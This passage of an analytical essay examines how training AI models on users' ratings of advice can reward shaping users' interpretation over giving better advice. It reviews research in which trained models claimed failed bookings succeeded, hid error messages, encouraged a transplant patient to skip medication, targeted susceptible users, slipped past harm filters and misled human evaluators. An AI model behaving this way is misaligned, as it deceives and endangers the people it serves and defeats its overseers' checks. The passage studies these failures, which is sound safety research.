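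About 76% of the people who had discussed a problem reported following the model's advice. When asked whether the advice had made them feel better, those who had followed it answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't. A developer with only these answers might reasonably conclude that the advice worked.

The control group's results make that conclusion much harder to defend. The model also gave advice during the conversations about hobbies, and about 60% of the control group reported following it. Those who did gave answers 0.98 points higher than those who didn't, nearly the same as the 1.00-point difference for personal advice.

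Luettgau and colleagues also combined several standard questionnaires into a single well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up this gap had closed, and the researchers could rule out all but a very small difference in either direction. People who followed advice gained more well-being than people who didn't, but this difference was at least as large in the control group. The researchers suggest that people who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better, or that some participants reported both because they thought the study expected it.

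Every measure here is a self-report, including whether people followed the advice, so it may not be obvious what a control group can add. It helps to break down the change that a person reports:

reported change = effect of the advice + change that would have happened anyway + change in how she reports

If researchers assign people to groups at random, the change that would have happened anyway should be about the same on average in each group, so it cancels when they subtract one group's average from the other's. Changes in how people report also cancel, but only if they are the same size in both groups. That's fairly plausible for general politeness toward a chatbot, since both groups in this trial had talked with the same model for the same time. But if only the answers one group received included a cheerful forecast, and the forecast raised that group's ratings, its effect would remain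 after the subtraction and look like a benefit of the advice, which the control group couldn't by itself reveal as an error.

In the trial, participants who talked with a version of the model that had their personal details were slightly more likely to follow its advice than those who got impersonal advice (78% against 74%), and those who followed it found it more helpful. The first group also had slightly higher well-being at the follow-up than the second, though no higher than the control group. Perhaps the details led to better advice, or perhaps people give kinder reports when they feel that an adviser knows them. Either could raise both the helpfulness and well-being scores, so these results don't show which happened.

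The trial shows that when people say they followed advice and felt better, this is weak evidence that the advice was the cause. It doesn't show that the advice was useless. Someone who asked how to prepare for a job interview might get the job and still score the same on a questionnaire about general well-being. The control conversation may also have had some value. And each participant had one conversation, with a model released in May 2024 that had extra filters to remove harmful advice.

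A control group can also reveal a benefit that users' reports would hide. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave some of 486 American students a well-being app with an AI chatbot for six weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. Loneliness fell in both groups, but more steeply among the app's users. If we looked only at the users, we would credit the app with their whole decline. On a broad questionnaire about flourishing, which covers things like meaning and relationships, the users' scores stayed level while the waiting students' scores fell slightly, which suggests that the app may have prevented a decline. Without the waiting students' scores, we would conclude that the app had no effect on flourishing.

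This study's waiting list is a weaker control than a conversation about hobbies, because the waiting students knew they had been given nothing to be grateful for. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out effects of feeling supported or of guessing what the study was for. Two of them work for the company that makes the app, and a third owns shares in it. When asked what using the app had been like, 58% of users mentioned better overall well-being. Cachia and colleagues treat this as support for their other results, but it has the same weakness as the men's praise for the Massachusetts program, since no user could compare herself with someone similar who hadn't had the app.

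Reports about an adviser can also change with time alone. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had people talk to a chatbot on five days, about a different relationship question each day, and analyzed data from 992 people who finished. One version of the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of a survey the participant had filled in, and a control version had no information about the participant. Ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness rose from day to day at about the same rate with all three versions.

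The control version kept no information about participants from one day to the next, so the rise in its ratings can't come from the chatbot getting to know people. It could come from familiarity, or people may have become better at getting useful answers, which would be a real gain. The study can't separate these explanations because it didn't measure how the advice turned out, and every group talked with a chatbot. About 10% of the people who completed the first day dropped out before the last, and if they were the less satisfied ones, the remaining participants' ratings would be too favorable. Developers therefore can't directly compare a rating from the fifth conversation with one from the first, even if the advice is equally good.

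### When self-reports are accurate

People's reports are more reliable in some conditions than these studies suggest. In the public service experiments described earlier, participants learned how well a service had performed, and their satisfaction followed its performance. They didn't have to notice the result themselves or work out its cause.

People can also be good at comparing things they have tried side by side. Memory Key's *study skills* summarizes an experiment in which two groups of adults learned pairs of items over several rounds of study and testing, and judged very accurately how likely they were to remember each pair. By contrast, *A Stability Bias in Human Memory* (Kornell and Bjork, 2009) reports 12 experiments in which people predicted how well they would do after studying a list between one and four times. They predicted little or no improvement from extra study, but they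 improved a great deal.

The two results are compatible, because a person can know which pairs she finds difficult without knowing how much another hour of study would help. Similarly, Ana may be a good judge of which room in her house is coldest but a poor judge of how much gas the three measures saved. A developer would probably get a more reliable answer by asking her which measure was the most trouble than by asking how well the advice had worked. She experienced the trouble herself, but to judge the advice she would need to know how much gas she would have used that winter without the measures.

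Practice with feedback may also help. *Developing Midlife Metacognitive Strategy Training (M-MCST) program* describes a very small trial in which middle-aged adults predicted how many items they would remember and then took a test. After training, the typical gap between prediction and score fell from 5 items to 1.5. The gap also fell in an untrained group, from 6 to 3, so some of the improvement may have come from having taken the test before. Most people who follow advice get no such practice, because they change their heating or their career once and never see a measured result.

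Kardas and O'Brien (2018) found that repeatedly watching others perform a skill can lead people to overestimate how well they would do it themselves, before they have tried it and had any feedback. Similarly, a learner who has read an AI adviser's clear explanation might report that she now knows how to do something, but she would have to try it to find out whether she can.

People's reports can also get the broad trend right but miss a smaller difference. In the five-day study, participants said their conversations were becoming deeper and more intimate, and a count of the personal details in their messages also rose. But the count rose faster with the version of the chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, while participants' own ratings showed no such difference. The two measures aren't quite the same, since a person can reveal many trivial things, and the difference in the count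 was small. Still, training a model often involves comparing answers that differ only slightly, and reports that show a large trend may be too coarse for that.

### Errors without an adviser that learns

Nobody in these studies had trained the adviser to get better reports from people who tried its advice. The placebo inhaler stayed the same from the first visit to the last, however well patients rated it. Nobody rewarded the counselors in Massachusetts for how fondly the boys would remember them, and Luettgau and colleagues didn't adjust GPT-4o after reading the follow-up answers.

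The size of the errors therefore doesn't tell us how much a model could gain by exploiting them. An error that stays the same whatever the adviser says, like the weather in Ana's case, gives a model nothing to exploit, however large it is. Of the studies here, the montelukast trial comes closest to measuring an error that depends on the adviser's words, because it varied the wording while keeping the treatment the same. But the researchers chose the optimistic wording in advance, rather than adjusting it in response to patients' reports.

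## Why rewarding reports can reward shaping the interpretation

Unlike the advisers in those studies, a model trained on reports can come to exploit any error that depends on its words. An answer can influence the report through two chains of causes:

- answer → action → result → report
- answer → interpretation → report

Ana's rating can change because she interprets the bill differently, even if the bill itself is the same. The developer receives one number in April and can't tell how much of it came from the bill and how much from her interpretation.

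*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows what a diagram of this kind can prove. Its diagrams have points for the system's decision, its reward and whatever else matters, with arrows running from causes to effects. The paper asks whether a system could use some variable X as a tool. Suppose the system could choose how its decision affects X while leaving the decision's other effects alone. If that choice would change the expected reward, even if the system was already deciding as well as it could, the system has an "instrumental control incentive" on X. The paper proves that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the reward.

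Their example is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions, and her opinions affect what she clicks, so the diagram allows an incentive to influence her opinions. The system might, for instance, show posts that stir up strong emotions, because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. Similarly, the answer Ana gets affects her interpretation, which affects her rating. If the developer used the gas meter as the reward, the answer could still affect the reward through her interpretation, since encouragement can keep her turning the thermostat down. But her interpretation could then raise the reward only by leading her to save gas.

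If a diagram has no such chain, there is no incentive, whatever numbers are filled in. A chain makes an incentive possible but doesn't guarantee one. Everitt and colleagues point out that their method can't compare the strength of incentives.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), from the same research program, distinguishes tampering with the rule that produces the reward from tampering with the information the rule receives. A self-driving car tampers with the information if it exploits a fault in its GPS receiver so that it appears to have arrived. Here both the rule and the information are in Ana's head. An answer affects the information if it changes how much she thinks she saved, and it affects the rule if it changes how much she expected to save, because she judges the result against that expectation. A model can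 change these beliefs with ordinary sentences, without having to discover an unusual fault as the car would.

### The argument and an example

The argument that rewarding reports rewards shaping has four premises:

1. The report depends on the user's interpretation as well as on the result, and the answer can change both.
2. Training makes the kinds of answer that earn better reports more frequent.
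3. Some answers that the model can produce raise the report more easily by changing the interpretation than by improving the result.
4. Nothing else in training holds those answers back.

If all four are true, the model will write more and more answers that shape the interpretation. The evidence that words can change reports is mixed but hard to dismiss, and this kind of training makes highly rated answers more frequent. It is more debatable whether shaping is easier and whether other parts of training prevent it.

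To see how shaping could be easier, suppose that Ana's rating follows a simple formula, in pounds:

rating = 3 + (perceived saving − expected saving) / 50

She gives a 3 if the advice saved what she expected, and one more point for every £50 above that. This is a version of Oliver's model of satisfaction in which expectation matters only as a standard of comparison.

Answer A recommends the thermostat, the door and the spare radiator, and its estimates are roughly right. Answer B recommends something much less useful, such as closing the curtains at dusk. It also overstates by £80 what Ana would have paid without the advice, and forecasts a saving of only £30.

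| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual saving | £120 | £20 |
| Saving Ana perceives | £120 | £100 |
| Saving she expected | £100 | £30 |
| Her rating | 3.4 | 4.4 |

Ranking the answers by the meter would put A first, because B's advice saves £100 less. That difference lowers B's score by 2 points, but the inflated comparison case adds 1.6 and the lower forecast adds 1.4, so B finishes a point ahead.

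Under this formula, the model earns the same reward for saving Ana another £50 as for lowering her expectation by £50. Lowering her expectation is easier, because the model only has to write a lower number. To save her another £50, it has to find a measure that suits a house it has never seen, and she has to carry it out all winter.

The example relies on low expectations raising ratings, which the experiments on public services gave good reason to doubt. If Ana's expectation had no effect on her rating, B would finish 0.4 points behind A. B would have to inflate the comparison case by another £20 to match A, and the larger the exaggeration, the less likely she is to believe it.

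### Does the model have to plan for April?

The model writes its answer in October and has no contact with Ana when she fills in a form in April. It may seem unlikely that the model would work out how a sentence about last year's prices will affect what she reports.

The argument requires an incentive to shape the interpretation and a training procedure that finds answers which exploit that incentive. It doesn't require the system to intend this. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) ties intention to a system's reasons for choosing its strategy. In their paper on tampering, Everitt and colleagues note that "competence often precedes comprehension" and leave open whether a system must reason about causes to exploit its reward.

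*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes how this selection works. In the idealized case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training favors reward. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Neither step depends on whether the model foresees the reward. Suppose the original model writes answer A 99 times in 100 and answer B once, and B's reward is one point higher. Training then multiplies the odds of B against A by e^β. If β is 1, B's share rises from 1% to about 3%. If β is 5, it rises to about 60%, and if β is 10, to more than 99%.

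Under gentle training, a feature becomes more frequent if the original model's answers that have it receive higher rewards, on average, than those that don't. Shapira and colleagues use this result to explain why models come to agree with users' false beliefs, but the mathematics applies to any feature, including a low forecast. If the original model's inflated estimates mostly came with terrible advice, those answers might receive lower rewards on average, and gentle training would make them rarer. Harder training gives more weight to the highest rewards, so a few very highly rated answers with inflated estimates could make them more common instead. The change is small if the original model's answers almost never have the feature, because training has few examples to reinforce.

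A developer can get a similar effect without changing the model by having it write several answers and sending the user the one a reward model scores highest. Shapira and colleagues show that this also favors whatever features the highest-scoring answers tend to have.

Carroll and colleagues raise a better objection, about limited data. Suppose a sentence raises ratings by 0.2 points, while other causes make individual ratings vary by about a point. A developer would need roughly 400 ratings with the sentence and 400 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and much the same noise affects training.

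But an extra £10 of savings also raises Ana's rating by 0.2 points, so it's just as hard to detect. A shortage of reports makes it slower to learn either to give better advice or to make low forecasts, and it may slow learning to give better advice more. Advice about sealing doors helps only people with drafty doors, whereas a low forecast can appear in answers about heating, sleep or learning Spanish, so training could pool the ratings from all of them. This advantage is plausible but hasn't been measured, and it would shrink if the effect of forecasts on people varied across subjects.

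### Good advice with the same flattering text

The model could also give an answer C that combines A's advice with B's text. Ana would expect to save £30, actually save £120 and think she had saved £200. The formula gives 6.4, so she would give a 5, the top of the scale. A model trained hard enough on her ratings should switch from B to C, and she would then get the useful advice.

Rewarding reports doesn't necessarily ruin the advice. Savings still raise the rating, so training still favors advice that saves money to some extent. But the developer can learn less from the ratings. With this text, any advice that saves £50 or more earns a 5, because Ana perceives a saving of £130 and expected £30. A plan that saves £50 gets the same rating as one that saves £120, so the developer can't use the ratings to tell them apart, and training doesn't favor the better plan.

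If homes changed and the three measures became less useful, the ratings would stay at 5 until the saving fell below £50. Until then, the developer wouldn't notice the decline and it wouldn't affect training. Even without a maximum rating, a poor plan with a large exaggeration could get a higher rating than a good plan with a small one.

### Users who find out, and users who were never fooled

B's lead over A depends on Ana believing the inflated figure. Suppose a friend shows her how to correct for the weather, and she finds she saved only £20. She had expected £30, so she gives B a 2.8, less than A would have earned.

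If everyone who finds out reacts this way, B still has the higher average rating as long as fewer than five users in eight find out. If they instead resent the exaggeration and give a 1, B keeps its lead only if fewer than about three in ten find out. Users who discover the exaggeration can therefore keep it from earning B a higher average rating, even when many others never discover it, if they are angry enough. They also have to discover it before they report, which helps explain the appeal of asking later.

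Ana can tell from her bill that a forecast was far too optimistic, but not that the comparison case was inflated, and few people have a friend who knows enough about degree days to notice. A low forecast is also fairly unlikely to be caught, because when the result beats it, Ana is more likely to think the advice was good than that the forecast was dishonest.

Most users may be hard to fool. If only one in four believed B's figure and the others worked out their true saving, B would average 3.2 and lose to A. That protects users from B, which gives up £100 of real savings for the sake of its text, but it protects them less when the model adds the same exaggeration to A's advice. Users who ignore the exaggeration rate the answer as before and those who believe it rate it higher, so the average rises unless enough people notice the exaggeration and mark the answer down.

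The model may also be able to tell users apart. Someone who asks about kilowatt-hours per degree day shows that she can check an estimate. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found in simulations that training could produce manipulation aimed at susceptible users, even when only 2% of users were susceptible. If a model can do this, the average user's skepticism does little to protect users who are more susceptible.

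### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models training based on the judgments of an evaluator who can't see everything that happened. She sees observations, such as a log of a program's messages, forms a belief about what happened, and tends to prefer whatever seems better under that belief. The developer then trains the system in the usual way, as if she had seen everything. Lang, Foote and colleagues proved that when the observations contain no randomness, training with unlimited comparisons leads to the strategy that looks best to her, which may not be the best one.

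The evaluator can err in either direction. A strategy's overestimation error is how much too highly she values what happened, averaged over every case and counting zero where she doesn't overvalue it. Its underestimation error is the corresponding average for valuing things too low. Lang and colleagues use these quantities to define two failures, relative to the strategy that is truly best:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the system's strategy has a higher overestimation error and looks better to the evaluator.
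- *Overjustification*: the system's strategy has a lower underestimation error but is actually worse.

They proved that, if the observations contain no randomness, a strategy that looks best but isn't must involve at least one of these failures.

In one of their examples, a software agent has installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point to the user. It can stop there or try to install CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics processors. Success brings the total to 11, and failure lowers it to −4. The agent can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because the user dislikes having failures hidden.

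Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. When it fails and the agent has hidden the errors, CUDA doesn't appear in the log. The evaluator thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped after installing the driver (worth 1) or hid a failure (worth −5), so she values this log at −2.

| Strategy | Value if it succeeds | True value if it fails | Evaluator's estimate if it fails | True average | Average as it looks to her |
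|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 11 | −4 | −4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 11 | −5 | −2 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Hiding errors is worse for the user but looks a point better. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation error of 1.5. It happens even though the evaluator already puts the chance of a hidden failure at one half. With these values, she would have to put it above five-sixths before hiding errors stopped looking better.

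Too much suspicion causes the other failure. Suppose the installation succeeds only one time in ten, so the agent should stop after the driver. That choice is worth 1, but an evaluator who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure will value it at −4.4. Trying the installation with every error visible is worth −2.5, and she values it correctly. Training therefore leads the agent to make an attempt that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues simulated training with both sets of numbers and got these two strategies.

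An adviser could also overjustify, for example by telling Ana to read her meter every morning and write down the temperature. Her April report would be much more accurate, but if the readings took time she could have spent insulating the loft, she would be worse off.

But the theorem doesn't quite cover Ana's case. It assumes that what the evaluator sees depends only on the state of the world, and that she interprets the same observations in the same way whatever the system does. Lang and colleagues exclude systems that tell people how things turned out, such as one that manages someone's assets and falsely assures the owner that they're growing. A model that advises Ana can change what she thinks her bill means without changing the bill.

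*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the earlier result as a simple inequality: a worse strategy can look best only if the evaluation errors favor it by at least as much as it loses in true value. This is arithmetic, so it holds whatever the source of the errors. In pounds above expectation, Ana's rating credits A with £20 when it saved £120, an error of −£100, and credits B with £70 when it saved £20, an error of +£50. The errors therefore favor B by £150, which exceeds the £100 it loses in real savings. The remaining £50 is B's one-point lead.

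The inequality also shows that a small deception can be enough. If one plan saves £10 more than another, an £11 difference in the errors is enough to reverse their order. Training often compares answers that give nearly the same advice, so slight differences in the surrounding text could often decide which one it favors.

Hidden facts are one source of such errors, but *RLHS* (2025) argues that the errors arise more generally when evaluators are uncertain about the present or the future. By April, Ana knows what she paid, but she is still uncertain about what she would have paid otherwise, and waiting won't resolve that.

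A developer might try to correct for the evaluator's beliefs. In four simulated cases where ordinary training had failed, Lang and colleagues gave the training procedure the evaluator's exact beliefs, and it found the best strategy in three. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation left the same log whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages, so the procedure couldn't infer from the evaluator's choices how much she valued success with and without suppression.

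*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this approach. In the simplest cases, it recommends giving the reward model only what the person saw, so that it can't learn to reward things she never noticed. That wouldn't help much with Ana, because she saw the inflated estimate. The developer would need to know how each answer had changed her beliefs.

In principle, Ana could make the correction herself. Lang and colleagues consider an evaluator who knows the system's exact strategy and reasons perfectly about it, so that the ratings are right on average, but they call this case unrealistic. Ana would have to know how often the model exaggerates the comparison case and by how much, and update that knowledge each time training changed the model.

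### What else in training might hold shaping back

Developers rarely train a model on a single signal, so the premise that nothing else restrains shaping is the easiest of the four to deny. The formula Shapira and colleagues use already includes one restraint, a penalty for departing from the original model. It works best against answers the original model hardly ever wrote. If β is 5, an answer it wrote one time in a hundred needs a reward about 0.9 points higher than a common answer's to become roughly as frequent, and an answer it wrote one time in a million needs a reward about 2.8 points higher. An outrageous lie about Ana's bill might be that rare, but a generous estimate of what she would have paid is an ordinary answer.

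The developer can also penalize an unwanted feature directly. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic, while changing the trained model as little as possible. But someone has to recognize the feature before it can be penalized. That's feasible when a user claims something known to be false and the model agrees. It's much harder in the comparison case, because nobody knows exactly what Ana would have paid. A fact-checker might catch the claim that her bill would have doubled, but an estimate that was £80 too high could easily pass as cautious.

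Another option is to change the reward so that influencing the user doesn't increase it. For the system that recommends posts, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's preferences instead of her real clicks. Changing her opinions would then not raise the reward, provided that the predictions describe her as she was before the system influenced her.

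*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) applies this idea to anything "delicate", its term for whatever the designer thinks the system shouldn't use as a means to reward. In a small test, a person is standing on a short path to a goal. An ordinary agent pushes him into a river and takes the short path. When the designers calculate the agent's reward as if he were still standing there, it takes the long way round.

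For Ana, the delicate part would be how she interprets her result. The developer would base the reward on the rating she would have given her actual result if the answer hadn't changed how she saw it. Nobody observes that rating, so the developer could try to estimate it from users who received the advice without the surrounding text, but those users might follow the advice less faithfully and so get different results. The method would also stop rewarding answers for making reports more accurate through honest explanations, such as how to correct for the weather.

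If the developer has meter readings from even a minority of homes, adding them to the reward would directly penalize answer B. Without readings, the developer has to rely on general restraints, such as including safety examples in training or using a second model to filter out manipulative conversations. Williams and colleagues tried both restraints in their simulations. These helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation.

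## Training experiments in which the user's rating was the reward

The argument that rewarding an AI for users' reports also rewards it for shaping those reports has so far relied on hypothetical figures, theorems and studies of advisers that didn't learn. In late 2024, Williams and colleagues tested part of it by training a model on its users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and used other language models to simulate the users.

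In each round of training, the model talked with many simulated users, and a language model told to take the user's point of view rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers kept the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as examples to imitate and the worst-rated sixteenth as examples to avoid. These stood in for the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that a developer might collect. The researchers trained the model on both sets and used the updated model in the next round.

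Before training, the model behaved well in almost every setting, but harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern with Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

### A booking that failed

In one setting, simulated users asked the model to book a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or tickets to an event. The booking tool always failed, and only the model could see the error message. The users tended to give low ratings when the model told them about the error.

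The model learned three ways of avoiding this. Sometimes it claimed success, telling one user that it had reserved a rooftop table for an anniversary dinner. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of booking, asking one whether she really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Other times it carried on as if nothing had happened and asked for more details.

In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll (2024) points out that users don't have to be gullible for this to happen. Nobody can check a booking from inside the conversation, so the model can fool any user. Lang and colleagues' software agent benefited in the same way, by hiding its errors from someone who saw only part of what had happened.

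The false claim earns a high rating only because the rating is immediate. The couple will find out at the restaurant that the claim was false, and a rating given the next morning would probably be terrible. A user who was talked out of her trip has no failed booking to discover, and she may even remember the remark about the weather as good advice. Neither she nor Ana, who was told that a suggestion would lower her bills in years to come, sees anything that looks like a failure.

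### Acting first and rating afterwards

Another setting, called action advice, is closer to Ana's situation because the user acts before she gives her last rating. The user asks whether to do something risky, such as gambling online or skipping her medication. After the model replies, a second language model estimates how likely she is to go ahead, and a random draw based on that estimate determines whether she does. She then tells the model how it went. The reward is the average of her ratings, including her rating of the model's response to this news.

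In one conversation, a transplant patient was tempted to skip a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection. The trained model advised the patient to "trust your gut" and added that one missed dose was unlikely to matter much. The patient skipped the dose and wrote back that the day had been amazing. Training greatly increased the share of users who took the harmful action and taught the model to leave out the risks.

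The model raised its reward here by changing what the simulated patient did, not how the patient interpreted the result. The researchers had decided in advance that the action would feel good, so the patient had a good day and reported it truthfully. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, but it is more plausible over the short term. A real patient who skips a pill with unpleasant side effects may well feel better that afternoon, and an early report would miss the harm.

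In this setting, training can teach a model to give dangerous advice if that advice leads to pleasant reports from users, but the setting doesn't show whether training also teaches the model wording that makes the same result sound better.

Williams and colleagues also tried training over longer conversations, of up to ten turns. Training became unstable, and the model did no more harm than it had in conversations of one or two turns. They blame their training method and don't conclude that longer delays are safe.

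### When few users are susceptible

In both settings, all the users rated in ways the model could exploit. That assumption is reasonable for bookings, but people differ in how they respond to encouragement. So the researchers varied the users in a third setting, where simulated users told the model about problems such as addiction or anger. Most of them rewarded appropriate help. A minority gave high ratings to replies that approved of whatever they were tempted to do, and the model had notes that described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

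Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them in harmful behavior while treating the rest appropriately. It could also identify susceptible users without the word "gullible" in the notes. In a version where half the users were susceptible and the notes differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, it learned which color marked the users who would reward it. When the opening messages were identical too, it had to rely on what users wrote next, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users.

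Standard tests mostly failed to detect these habits. Williams and colleagues used two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored almost the same as the original. The model that lied about bookings scored exactly the same as before training, and the one trained on action advice scored better than before. Yet the habits spread beyond the situations that had produced them, since a model trained only on action advice also lied consistently about bookings.

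The researchers had some models write out their reasoning before replying, which might have shown whether the manipulation was deliberate. Carroll describes one model that planned not to mention the harm of methamphetamine, reasoning that its duty as a therapist was to help the user feel hopeful. Almost all the reasoning similarly appealed to the user's good, although training had never rewarded written reasoning. Williams and colleagues caution that such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, which makes it weak evidence about intent.

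### Safety examples and filters

Adding examples of safe behavior to the training data did little to reduce harm, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of it. But in the setting with addiction and anger, the added examples made the model score better than the original model on the sycophancy and toxicity tests. A developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

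Filtering did somewhat better. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, removed harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried four versions of this filter, including one that scored harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best. In the conversations about addiction and anger, the filter caught most of the harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained.

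In the booking task, the filter could see the error message and had been told that hiding errors from the user is deception. It stopped the model from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. One user wanted a film festival pass but worried about reading subtitles. The model agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first, without ever mentioning the error. Both remarks are reasonable, which is presumably why the filter didn't catch them.

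Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, because manipulation still gets high ratings and so returns in a subtler form. A filter for Ana's heating advice wouldn't even have an error message to compare with what the model said.

Language models gave all of these ratings, following prompts the researchers wrote. The experiments therefore test whether training finds and strengthens whatever behavior a given set of ratings rewards. They don't measure how often real people give such ratings.

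### Real people and wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect on real people. They trained two models of about 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote short programs. Both tasks have known right answers, so the researchers could compare people's beliefs with the truth.

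For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One imitated people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other imitated the choices of users on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and pick the better one. For the programs, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people had mostly checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

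Then 35 people evaluated the arguments and 10 students evaluated the programs, without knowing whether an output came from before or after this training. They had three minutes for an argument and ten for a program, and they earned more for judging correctly.

| Task and reward | Change in how often people approved | How often people judged wrongly | How often people accepted a wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
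| Questions, imitated judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, imitated Chatbot Arena choices | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed can't explain the rise. With the reward that imitated judgments of arguments, people did worse than chance. They were still trying, since they used the full three minutes before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

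The trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. Its programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on writing tests, which the programs tended to pass. In one case, the original model's program passed 58% of the full set of tests and the trained model's passed only 27%. Evaluators easily found the mistake in the original model's clearer code but missed the problems in the trained model's. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. A method that had worked almost perfectly on a deliberately sabotaged model did little better than chance on the trained model.

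An experiment in an appendix rewarded the model only if its answer was correct or its program passed every test. Correctness rose, while people's approval rose only slightly or fell. People's acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than under the rewards that imitated human judgment. The comparison used 160 of the original 250 problems, and it shows that the effect was much weaker but doesn't prove that it disappeared.

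Of these experiments, this one offers the closest contrast between rewarding a person's verdict and rewarding a separate check. The task was the same, but a persuasive argument for a wrong answer could earn a reward only when a reward model that imitated people did the scoring, not when an answer key was used. When the reward depended only on the answer key, the model's explanations were generally unconvincing, and people often said they were unsure. That is a drawback, but being unsure about a wrong answer is better than confidently accepting it.

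The programs are a less clear case because their reward, passing the two easiest tests, was as independent of anyone's opinion as Ana's gas meter is. But those tests covered very little, and training on them still produced programs that fooled people more often. When a check covers only a small part of what matters, a model can learn to do well on that part, and people who look at the same part will be fooled too.

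In both tasks, the evaluators judged an answer they had just read, not advice they had followed. They had the passage in front of them or could run the program, so many could probably have found the truth with more time. Ana, however, can never observe what would have happened if she hadn't taken the advice.

### Ratings from real users

Training on real users would have required Williams and colleagues to release a manipulative model repeatedly, which they considered expensive and possibly unethical. They argue that the results with paid evaluators probably understate the problem, because a model usually has no information about a paid evaluator, while users reveal a good deal about themselves. That's plausible for flattery, but users can also have more at stake than an evaluator with three minutes and a small bonus, so Ana may study her gas bill more closely than a stranger would.

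Some companies train on feedback from real users. Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to do this. They think one chatbot's messages resemble those of their own trained models, and they suggest that the cause could be the same. However, such platforms may also attract more vulnerable people.

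The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made ChatGPT sycophantic, gives better evidence because its thumbs-up signal came from people using a real product. But that signal was only one of several changes, so we can't tell how much it contributed to the flattery. Users can also enjoy flattery as soon as they read it, so the episode is weak evidence of what a model would learn from ratings given weeks later, after people had tried its advice.

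The models in the two 2024 experiments were also small and far weaker than current ones. We can't tell from these experiments whether a more capable model would find subtler ways to please its users or hold more firmly to its safety training.

None of these studies trained a model on what real people reported after following its advice and seeing the result. Williams and colleagues simulated the people, and *RLHS* simulates both the people and their hindsight. Wen and colleagues used real people, but there were no later results for them to report. Luettgau and colleagues followed real people for two to three weeks after GPT-4o had advised them, but didn't train the model on their replies.

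Each round of training has to wait for reports on the previous round, which is a practical obstacle. In the simulations, harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, so an experiment might not need many. Five rounds would take about ten weeks if each wait were two weeks, but five winters if the advice were about heating, like Ana's.

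## Whether asking after the result removes the incentive

A developer who can't wait five winters could simulate the result instead. *RLHS*, a paper by Liang and colleagues at Princeton University, proposes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A language model predicts what would happen after a user acted on an answer, and the rater sees that prediction before rating the answer. Besides saving time, the method is meant to address a problem with immediate ratings. Liang and colleagues think these ratings go wrong because they depend on the rater's forecast of the result, and the answer can make that forecast too optimistic.

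### Foresight and hindsight

To rate advice before following it, a user has to guess how it will turn out. Let *s* stand for the facts about the world, such as which features a television has, *z* for the user's state of mind at the end of the conversation, and θ for her preferences. EU(*s*, *z*; θ) is the total benefit she can expect if the facts are *s* and she acts as someone in state of mind *z* would. *RLHS* defines two values, which average this same quantity over different probabilities:

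- foresight value = average of EU(*s*, *z*; θ), using the probabilities she believes after the conversation
- hindsight value = average of EU(*s*, *z*; θ), using the probabilities that a separate model of the world assigns

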